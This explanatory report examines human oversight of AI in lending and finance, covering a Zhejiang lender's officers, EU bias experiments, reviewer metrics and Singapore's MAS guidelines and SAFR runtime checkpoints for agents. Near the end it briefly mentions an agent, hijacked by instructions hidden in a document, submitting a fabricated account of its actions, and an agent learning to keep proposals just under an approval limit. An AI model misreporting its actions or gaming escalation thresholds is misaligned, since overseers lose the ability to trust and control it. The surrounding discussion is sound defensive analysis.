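At a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers made the decisions until 2020. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application by itself. The lender then brought officers back, partly because a new 24% cap on interest limited how much it could charge risky borrowers, and partly because competition was pushing it towards customers whose prospects were harder to judge from data.

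The system now examines more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A randomly assigned officer talks online with the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what those loans would have earned on the system's terms.

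On average, the officers added to profit, mainly by changing the size of the loan. But the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount borrowed. The researchers looked for circumstances in which officers did better or worse, and the table converts their ranges into percentage points of the amount borrowed.

| Circumstance | Examples | Approximate effect on the officer's contribution |
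|---|---|---|
| Information outside the data | Notes on family support, or the reason for a lawsuit | +0.2 to +0.5 |
| Conflicting incentives | Officer and borrower share a hometown; officer lags behind colleagues in loans approved | −0.6 to −1.0 |
| Distrust of the system, or tiredness | Asking for data the system had already used; busy hours; days around national holidays | −0.2 to −1.4 |

On a loan of 300,000 yuan, one percentage point is 3,000 yuan. A well-informed conversation might add about 1,000 yuan, and a hometown tie or a sales target could cost about 2,000 to 3,000 yuan.

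In July 2024 the lender began explicitly evaluating officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Afterwards, officers' private information added more value and conflicting incentives did less damage. But distrust and tiredness did more damage, perhaps because officers who feared blame for a default second-guessed the system more often.

The study was observational, so hometown ties and busy hours may partly be proxies for other factors. It also covers only approved loans, so an officer who turned away good applicants would look no worse in its figures.

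Even so, the average gain is notable because research in other fields gives little reason to expect it. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combinations did better where people alone had outperformed the AI. The officers in Zhejiang probably had an advantage over most participants in such experiments because they could question the applicant.

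Researchers also found a gain in a field experiment on loan evaluation, in which they varied whether evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. Tian Lu of Arizona State University explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing the reasons made evaluators' overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. The useful overrides came mostly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other or the applicant's file. For example, a hypothetical recommendation might cite stable employment for an applicant whose payslips come from three employers in a year.

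People and the algorithm together rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu did not say in the interview how large the gains were, but did say that evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

Explanations don't always help. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers described an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An explanation is probably most useful when the reviewer can check it against something else, such as a payslip. Britain's bank regulator has also warned that the software used to produce these explanations can identify the wrong cause.

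### When the advice is unfair

EU law relies partly on human oversight to stop AI from discriminating. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research arm, tested this safeguard with 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

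The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending version, each received a loan of 100 tokens that grew to 300, and could return any amount. They then trained two models to predict who would return the most. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Some worked alone, some saw advice from the fair model, and others from the generic one. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had returned, which gave them a reason to choose well. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

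The warning made no visible difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and followed neither very closely. Even when the model scored one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but as a group they earned no more than the people who worked alone.

But the advice still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. Participants who worked alone also favoured Germans, and the fair model did not correct this.

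Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as reluctance to trust the algorithm rather than automation bias. The distinction matters less to applicants, because participants rejected enough good advice to lose the benefit of the model's accuracy and accepted enough biased advice to reproduce its discrimination. A high override rate therefore does not prove that reviewers are filtering out a model's bias, since they may be overriding the model for other reasons.

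The researchers interviewed thirteen of the participants afterwards. The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so telling reviewers to follow their conscience might not achieve much.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in a summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported. The second is plausible, since the participants had biases of their own, but the experiment differed greatly from bank lending. Returning tokens in a game measures generosity at least as much as ability to repay, and no participant had to justify a refusal to a regulator.

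In their study of real car loans, Jansen and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences between loans, the automated system's share of loans did not vary significantly with the share of Black, Asian or Hispanic workers near the dealership. This is mildly reassuring about automation, but the data describe neighbourhoods rather than individual borrowers and cover only people who got loans.

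### Few trials, older models

Only a few field studies compare human and automated lending, and each covers a single lender or platform. Indarte wondered whether algorithms would do as well in small-business lending, where private information matters more. She pointed out that car owners have an unusual reason to keep paying: "You can sleep in your car, but you can't drive your house to work". A formula that works for car loans may therefore do less well with mortgages.

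Khoei finds it puzzling that some lenders still rely mainly on people for underwriting when automation appears to have such advantages. Private information could explain this, or the lenders may never have measured what their reviewers add.

The models are also older or simpler than the best available now. The car lender's system was a regression equation, Credit2B's neural network dates from 2017, and the Commission's researchers used small models trained on 528 people. The lender in Zhejiang uses more modern methods, but they still produce recommendations from tables of data. A language model can add a fluent paragraph on why the applicant deserves a loan. That paragraph might give a reviewer more to check, or it might only make the recommendation more persuasive, and we can't tell which from these studies.

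A better model may also make the same reviewer less useful. In the earlier referral example, the model was wrong in 12% of the files. A reviewer who caught half of those errors and wrongly overturned 5% of the correct decisions removed more errors than they added. If a new version is wrong in only 4% of the files, the same reviewer removes 2 errors per 100 files and adds 4.8, so the review now does more harm than good. A firm that upgrades its model should therefore retest its reviewers.

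### What a firm can measure

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but a low rate can mean either a good model or an inattentive reviewer. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers at different lenders each check 1,000 files and override the model 20 times.

| | Good model, careful reviewer | Poor model, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 20 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 16 | 16 |
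| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the model's errors caught | 80% | 16% |
| Errors left | 8 | 88 |

The second reviewer might correct only glaring mistakes, such as an income with an extra zero, and accept everything else. Checking the accuracy of the overrides doesn't expose this, because 80% of them are correct at both lenders. But of the 980 decisions that each reviewer accepted, 4 are wrong at the first lender and 84 are wrong at the second.

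A blind second review of a random sample of the accepted files by experienced underwriters would expose the difference. In a sample of 100, they would typically find about nine errors at the second lender and none at the first. The review takes skilled people's time. The underwriters can also be wrong, so the firm should look into disagreements rather than assume the second opinion is correct.

Planting test cases is a faster way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches. The firm takes old applications whose correct outcome it knows, adds a fault such as another person's debt or a payslip that doesn't match the stated income, and mixes them into the queue. It removes them before any decision takes effect. If the firm planted 50 faults as hard to spot as the model's real errors, the careful reviewer would catch about 40 and the inattentive one about 8.

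This method tests only for the kinds of error that staff have thought of. Reviewers who do well on mismatched payslips may still miss a bias that builds up over hundreds of ordinary files. The firm should also plant some unusual files that the model got right, or it will reward people for rejecting anything that looks odd. Reviewers should know that test cases exist, but not which files they are. They may well read more carefully, and the firm can use the test results as the feedback that the Commission's participants asked for.

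Time per case helps to explain the other figures. A reviewer who clears a file with eight documents in twenty seconds has not read it. A long time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the file, since it may have been open while they did something else, so it is better to record which documents they opened. The findings from Zhejiang suggest comparing accuracy in busy and quiet hours, before and after holidays, and between officers who are ahead of their targets and those who are behind. If accuracy drops in the busiest hours, shortening the queue may help more than another training course.

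### The applicants nobody lent to

Judging whether an override was right is harder in lending than in most work, because the lender learns the outcome only if it makes the loan.

| Model recommends | Reviewer decides | What the lender learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Refuse | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Approve | Refuse | Nothing |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |

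A reviewer who is too strict can look excellent if the firm counts only bad loans, because refused loans can't default. A reviewer who is too generous will eventually have to explain defaults, so a cautious reviewer has a good reason to refuse whenever in doubt.

Researchers also lack data on rejected applicants. Indarte noted that the ideal data for the car-loan study would include them. Costello and colleagues could not observe refusals directly, so in one check they treated a customer's disappearance from the records as a refusal. The studies therefore provide much more evidence about bad loans than about good applicants who were turned away.

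A lender can fill part of the gap by approving a random sample of the applicants whom the model would accept and a reviewer would refuse. Suppose it earns $600 on a loan that is repaid and loses $3,000 on one that defaults. It breaks even when the default rate is

600 / (600 + 3,000) ≈ 16.7%

If a lender approves 100 applicants its reviewer would have refused and 10 default, it makes $24,000 and learns that the reviewer was refusing good business. If 30 default, it loses $48,000 and learns that the reviewer was right. A lender that refuses thousands of people a year on the reviewer's judgment may still find that information worth the loss. It also has to consider the borrowers, because a default can damage someone's credit record for years.

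A lender that assigns files to reviewers at random, as the one in Zhejiang does, can learn something without making any extra loans. Suppose two reviewers each get 1,000 similar files. The lenient one approves 800, of which 48 default. The strict one approves 700, of which 28 default. The default rate on the additional loans is

(48 − 28) / (800 − 700) = 20%

This default rate is above the break-even rate of 16.7%, so the strict reviewer was right to refuse those applicants, at least for the lender's profit. If there had been only 10 additional defaults, the rate would have been 10% and the strict reviewer would have been turning away profitable borrowers.

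The calculation assumes that the lenient reviewer would also have approved everyone the strict one did. If the two look for different things, the additional 100 loans don't correspond to a specific group of applicants, and the 20% means little. The lender can check the assumption by giving both reviewers the same 200 files and seeing whether the lenient one approves nearly everyone the strict one does. Even if the assumption holds, the method provides no information about applicants both reviewers refuse.

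## Singapore: human oversight of AI and of agents that act

Each case in the lending experiments required one or two decisions, such as whether to lend and how much. An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. A firm can let the agent take some steps alone, require a person's approval for others and check the rest afterwards. In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. Three months earlier, MAS and a group of banks and payment companies had published a more detailed proposal for controlling each action an agent takes.

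### Guidelines for every firm and every kind of AI

Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. These include generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The American model risk guidance excludes both, and Britain's model risk principles leave out the many small lenders that Singapore's guidelines cover.

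*Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) lists MAS's four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of AI from other companies, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk.

A firm is accountable for the AI in its services even if another company developed, operates or provides it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) explains. A wealth manager that rents an agent from a software company therefore can't tell MAS that the agent's trades were the supplier's responsibility. This avoids one problem in the SCHUFA case, where the credit agency said the banks made the decisions and the banks couldn't explain the score. But MAS's expectations concern what firms owe the regulator,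 and don't by themselves give a refused customer the kind of explanation that European law requires.

Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, and another year to meet Sections 5 and 6, on controls over a system's life cycle and on the firm's capabilities. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents. Because the field changes quickly, a firm may well be using quite different agents by the time the life cycle controls apply.

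Project MindForge, which MAS launched in 2023, produced a risk management toolkit for firms in March 2026 with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* describes a handbook in four sections that follow the proposed guidelines, with a supplement of case studies from firms.

### Reliance as a measure of risk

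The draft guidelines, which MAS put out for consultation in November 2025, proposed three dimensions for judging how much an AI use matters. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) defines them as follows:

- Impact is the potential consequence if the AI fails or someone misuses it.
- Complexity comes from the technology, its novelty or its data.
- Reliance is the degree of human involvement or oversight in the process that the AI supports.

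Reliance serves much the same purpose as autonomy in Canada's guideline, but it is easier to apply because it concerns only how much people are involved. If a model changes its own settings, that would more naturally count as complexity.

The draft called for firms to assess both inherent and residual risk on these dimensions, according to Mondaq. A firm that does this could count the same reviewer twice. Suppose it scores each dimension from 1 to 3, and an automatic system gets 3 for impact, 2 for complexity and 3 for reliance, or 8 in total. If a person starts approving each case, reliance might drop to 1 and the inherent score to 6. If the firm then deducts another two points for human approval as a control, the residual score is 4, and one reviewer has halved the original figure. The firm should choose one of the two scores and count the reviewer only there.

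The draft also expected firms to document interventions and to account for automation bias and "decision fatigue" in human oversight. The lending study in Zhejiang, where tired loan officers made worse decisions, gives some support to both concerns. However, a record of interventions omits the errors that a tired reviewer accepts. The final wording takes precedence, so a firm that prepared from the draft needs to compare the two texts before settling its ratings or review procedures.

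### Authorising one action at a time

Validation can establish that a model generally works. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* points out that agents also raise the question of whether a particular action is acceptable in the circumstances at that moment.

MAS and its partners tried to answer it in a proposal published on 3 July 2026, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the system is operating. According to Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa were among the eight industry members that helped write the proposal. Treblle sells software that monitors traffic between computer systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not set supervisory expectations (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

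SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets out the components, which work roughly in this order:

1. The agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision.
2. The system checks the agent's identity against a register. It does this before evaluating anything else.
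3. It retrieves the relevant controls from the firm's rulebook, which can include company policy, regulation, product rules and the customer's own instructions.
4. A "disposition engine" compares the action with those controls and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
5. An audit log records the decision. The firm can add entries but can't quietly change old ones.

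Escalating an action sends it to a person before it takes effect. Observing lets the action go ahead but flags it for monitoring, as Fintech News Singapore explains. Five factors help determine the outcome: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is unusual. The paper sorts actions more by their consequences than by the technology behind them, an approach the American OCC also suggests in its framework for examiners.

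For each action, the log records the envelope, the mandate (the authority given to the agent), the rules applied, the outcome, the reason for it and how long each stage took.

Boksic reports that the paper describes a gap in existing controls: model risk teams check a system before the firm uses it and auditors check afterwards, but nobody checks when the system acts. This fairly describes much of banking but is too broad for share trading. Since 2011, American brokers have had to run automatic checks on orders before sending them, and Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed what could happen without effective checks. SAFR would extend a similar idea to payments, loans and insurance claims.

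### Rebalancing a client's portfolio

This invented example uses an agent at a wealth manager. A client has S$2 million invested and wants 60% of it in shares. After a rally, S$1.4 million, or 70%, is in shares, so the agent needs to sell S$200,000 of them and buy bonds.

The agent's mandate lets it sell up to S$100,000 of the client's shares in a month without approval. Before each sale, the checkpoint tests whether

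shares sold this month + sales in progress + proposed sale ≤ S$100,000

The agent plans to sell in lots of S$20,000. The first five pass, and the sixth would bring the total to S$120,000, so the agent has to ask. If the mandate limited only the size of each order and not the running total, the agent could sell all S$200,000 in ten permitted orders.

| Proposed action | Outcome | When a person sees it |
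|---|---|---|
| Sell S$20,000 of shares, five times | Auto-execute | Only if someone examines the log |
| Buy S$30,000 of a complex product the client has ruled out | Deny | Only if someone examines the log |
| Buy S$80,000 of government bonds | Auto-execute | Only if someone examines the log |
| Buy S$20,000 of a bond fund new to this client | Observe | Afterwards |
| Sell another S$100,000 of shares | Escalate | Before it takes effect |

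When the request arrives, shares make up 65% of the portfolio. The adviser can see the agent's reason, the target and the sales so far. The adviser also knows, though no database records it, that the client is buying a flat in the spring and will need money for the deposit. The adviser approves the sale but tells the agent to hold the proceeds in cash. Human review is most useful in cases like this, where the reviewer knows a relevant fact that the agent lacks.

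If the adviser is unavailable, the firm needs a rule for how long the agent waits and what happens after that. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper criticises today's escalations as often just an e-mail or a dashboard flag, with no deadline or audit record. The cautious rule is to do nothing until someone answers, but if shares fall by 10% in the meantime, the client loses S$10,000 on the shares that the agent wanted to sell. A rule that lets the trade proceed after an hour would limit the delay, but the adviser could then only object to the trade in time, and their approval would no longer be required. That would put the adviser on the loop instead of in it.

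### One task, several kinds of decision

It is hard to say whether this rebalancing was automated. A person approved only one of the six sales, or 17%, but that sale accounted for half of the money. Reporting the share of items that a person reviewed is a good idea for money-laundering alerts because they are roughly alike. For agents, the firm would have to report both the share of trades reviewed and their share of the money, and even then a large sale might be routine while a small purchase is unsuitable.

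*Model Risk Management for Agentic AI* describes an agent as a combination of a language model, instructions, tools, memory and guardrails, and regards the whole sequence of its steps as the main thing to control. Testing each part separately can give a flattering picture. If an agent takes 12 steps, gets each right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the task without an error with probability

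0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

so about one task in nine contains a mistake somewhere.

An early mistake can also make the later steps look correct. If the agent misreads the client's target as 50%, it concludes that it must sell S$400,000 of shares. It is allowed to make the first S$100,000 of sales, so those go through. It then requests approval to sell another S$300,000 and gives the 50% target as its reason. An adviser who compares the request only with the agent's explanation will find them consistent. To catch the error, the adviser has to check the target in the client's file.

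The explanation could also be false. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper acknowledges that an attacker could cause an agent to submit a fabricated but consistent account of what it did. An attacker might do this by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. Boksic recommends comparing the agent's account with an independent record of the requests it sent to other systems. Treblle has a commercial interest in supplying that record, but the advice is sensible whoever supplies it.

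Limits on each client's trades also don't cap the firm's total. If the wealth manager has 5,000 clients with similar portfolios, its agents could sell S$100,000 of shares for each client after a rally, or S$500 million in total, without anyone approving a trade. The rulebook can also limit the firm's total sales, but someone has to think to add that limit. In the Citigroup case, the London desk had a limit on each stock but no hard block on the whole basket.

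### Borrowed passwords

Customers, as well as firms, can use agents, and the simplest way to let one pay a bill is to give it the password to a bank account. On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised against this, saying there aren't enough safeguards to ensure that such tools act safely and follow their users' instructions (AsiaOne, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, 2026).

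When an agent uses the customer's password, the bank may be unable to tell it from the customer. The bank then can't check the agent against a register or apply stricter limits to it, and may record a payment as made by the customer when the customer never saw it. The bank also doesn't know about any limits the customer gave the agent, such as spending no more than S$500.

The agent would be much easier to control if it had its own identity and a mandate that the bank could read. The bank could refuse a S$600 payment and ask the customer about it, and the customer could cancel the agent's access without changing the password. SAFR's design allows for this because the firm's rulebook can include users' mandates. But the bank, the customer and the agent's maker would all have to use compatible systems, and one problem, according to the paper, is that firms have built their safeguards separately.

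MAS is promoting AI in finance, not trying to keep agents out. The day before Chia's warning, it announced initiatives with the Future of Finance Institute to support Singapore's national AI plans for financial services (MAS, 2026). The institute aims to speed up the adoption of new financial technology, according to MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026).

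### The industry's case for wider autonomy

Firms want agents to do more alone mainly because agents are faster than people. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that firms have applied SAFR to routine payments and treasury transactions, where agents acting within set mandates can improve efficiency and reduce friction. If an employee has to approve each transaction, the firm loses most of the benefit, and the employee spends the day confirming transactions that are nearly all correct.

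Wider autonomy could also improve the review that remains. Escalations from a wealth manager's agents would arrive in bunches, because a rally pushes many clients' portfolios away from their targets on the same day. The next table compares two limits for a team of four reviewers who have 1,800 working minutes a day between them. In both cases, 25 of the proposed sales above S$100,000 are wrong. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that reviewers catch more errors when they have more time.

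| | Limit of S$100,000 | Limit of S$150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales sent for approval | 500 | 180 |
| Minutes for each | 3.6 | 10 |
| Wrong sales among them | 25 | 15 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong sales caught | 5 | 9 |
| Wrong sales that take effect | 20 | 16 |

With the higher limit, ten wrong sales go through unreviewed, but reviewers catch enough of the others to leave fewer errors overall. This result depends on the catch rates. If reviewers with ten minutes caught only 30%, they would find four or five errors, and the firm would have given its agents more freedom without improving accuracy. The firm could also hire more reviewers, though companies hoping to save money on staff may be slow to suggest this.

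The argument for autonomy is weaker where a mistake is hard to undo. An agent that sells the wrong shares can usually buy them back later, at some cost, but money sent to a fraudster's account may be gone. The industry's own list of factors begins with reversibility, so SAFR gives firms a reason to keep people involved in such payments even when the amounts are small, though it doesn't require them to. Before MAS issued the final guidelines, its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, answered a question about whether SAFR could become mandatory, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS made no commitment.

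### Measuring the escalation points

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter to the editor published in The Business Times on 26 November 2026, argues that keeping a human in the loop is not a sufficient control by itself. It adds that banks should check whether the points at which agents must ask a person still match the risks as agents take on new tasks.

The wealth manager's S$100,000 limit, for example, was reasonable for selling shares because the money stayed in the client's account. If the firm later lets the same agent transfer cash to other banks and keeps the limit, the agent can send S$100,000 to the wrong person without approval. A reviewer who looks only at escalated requests won't notice the change.

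The SAFR log would make it easy to detect reviewers approving requests in eight seconds, or approving them faster as the queue grows. It would also make it easy to detect agents proposing many sales of S$99,000, just under the limit, much as the American car underwriters made unusually many loans just below the point where they had to charge more. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks quickly might learn to keep its proposals under the limit without anyone intending it.

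Nobody can tell from the log whether a trade was right, so experienced staff still have to check a sample of actions, including those that went through automatically. In the rebalancing example, an adviser who checked only the escalated sale would miss the new bond fund, which might charge high fees or lock up money the client needs for the flat. The fund was flagged under "observe", but the flag protects the client only if somebody reads it while the firm can still sell the holding.
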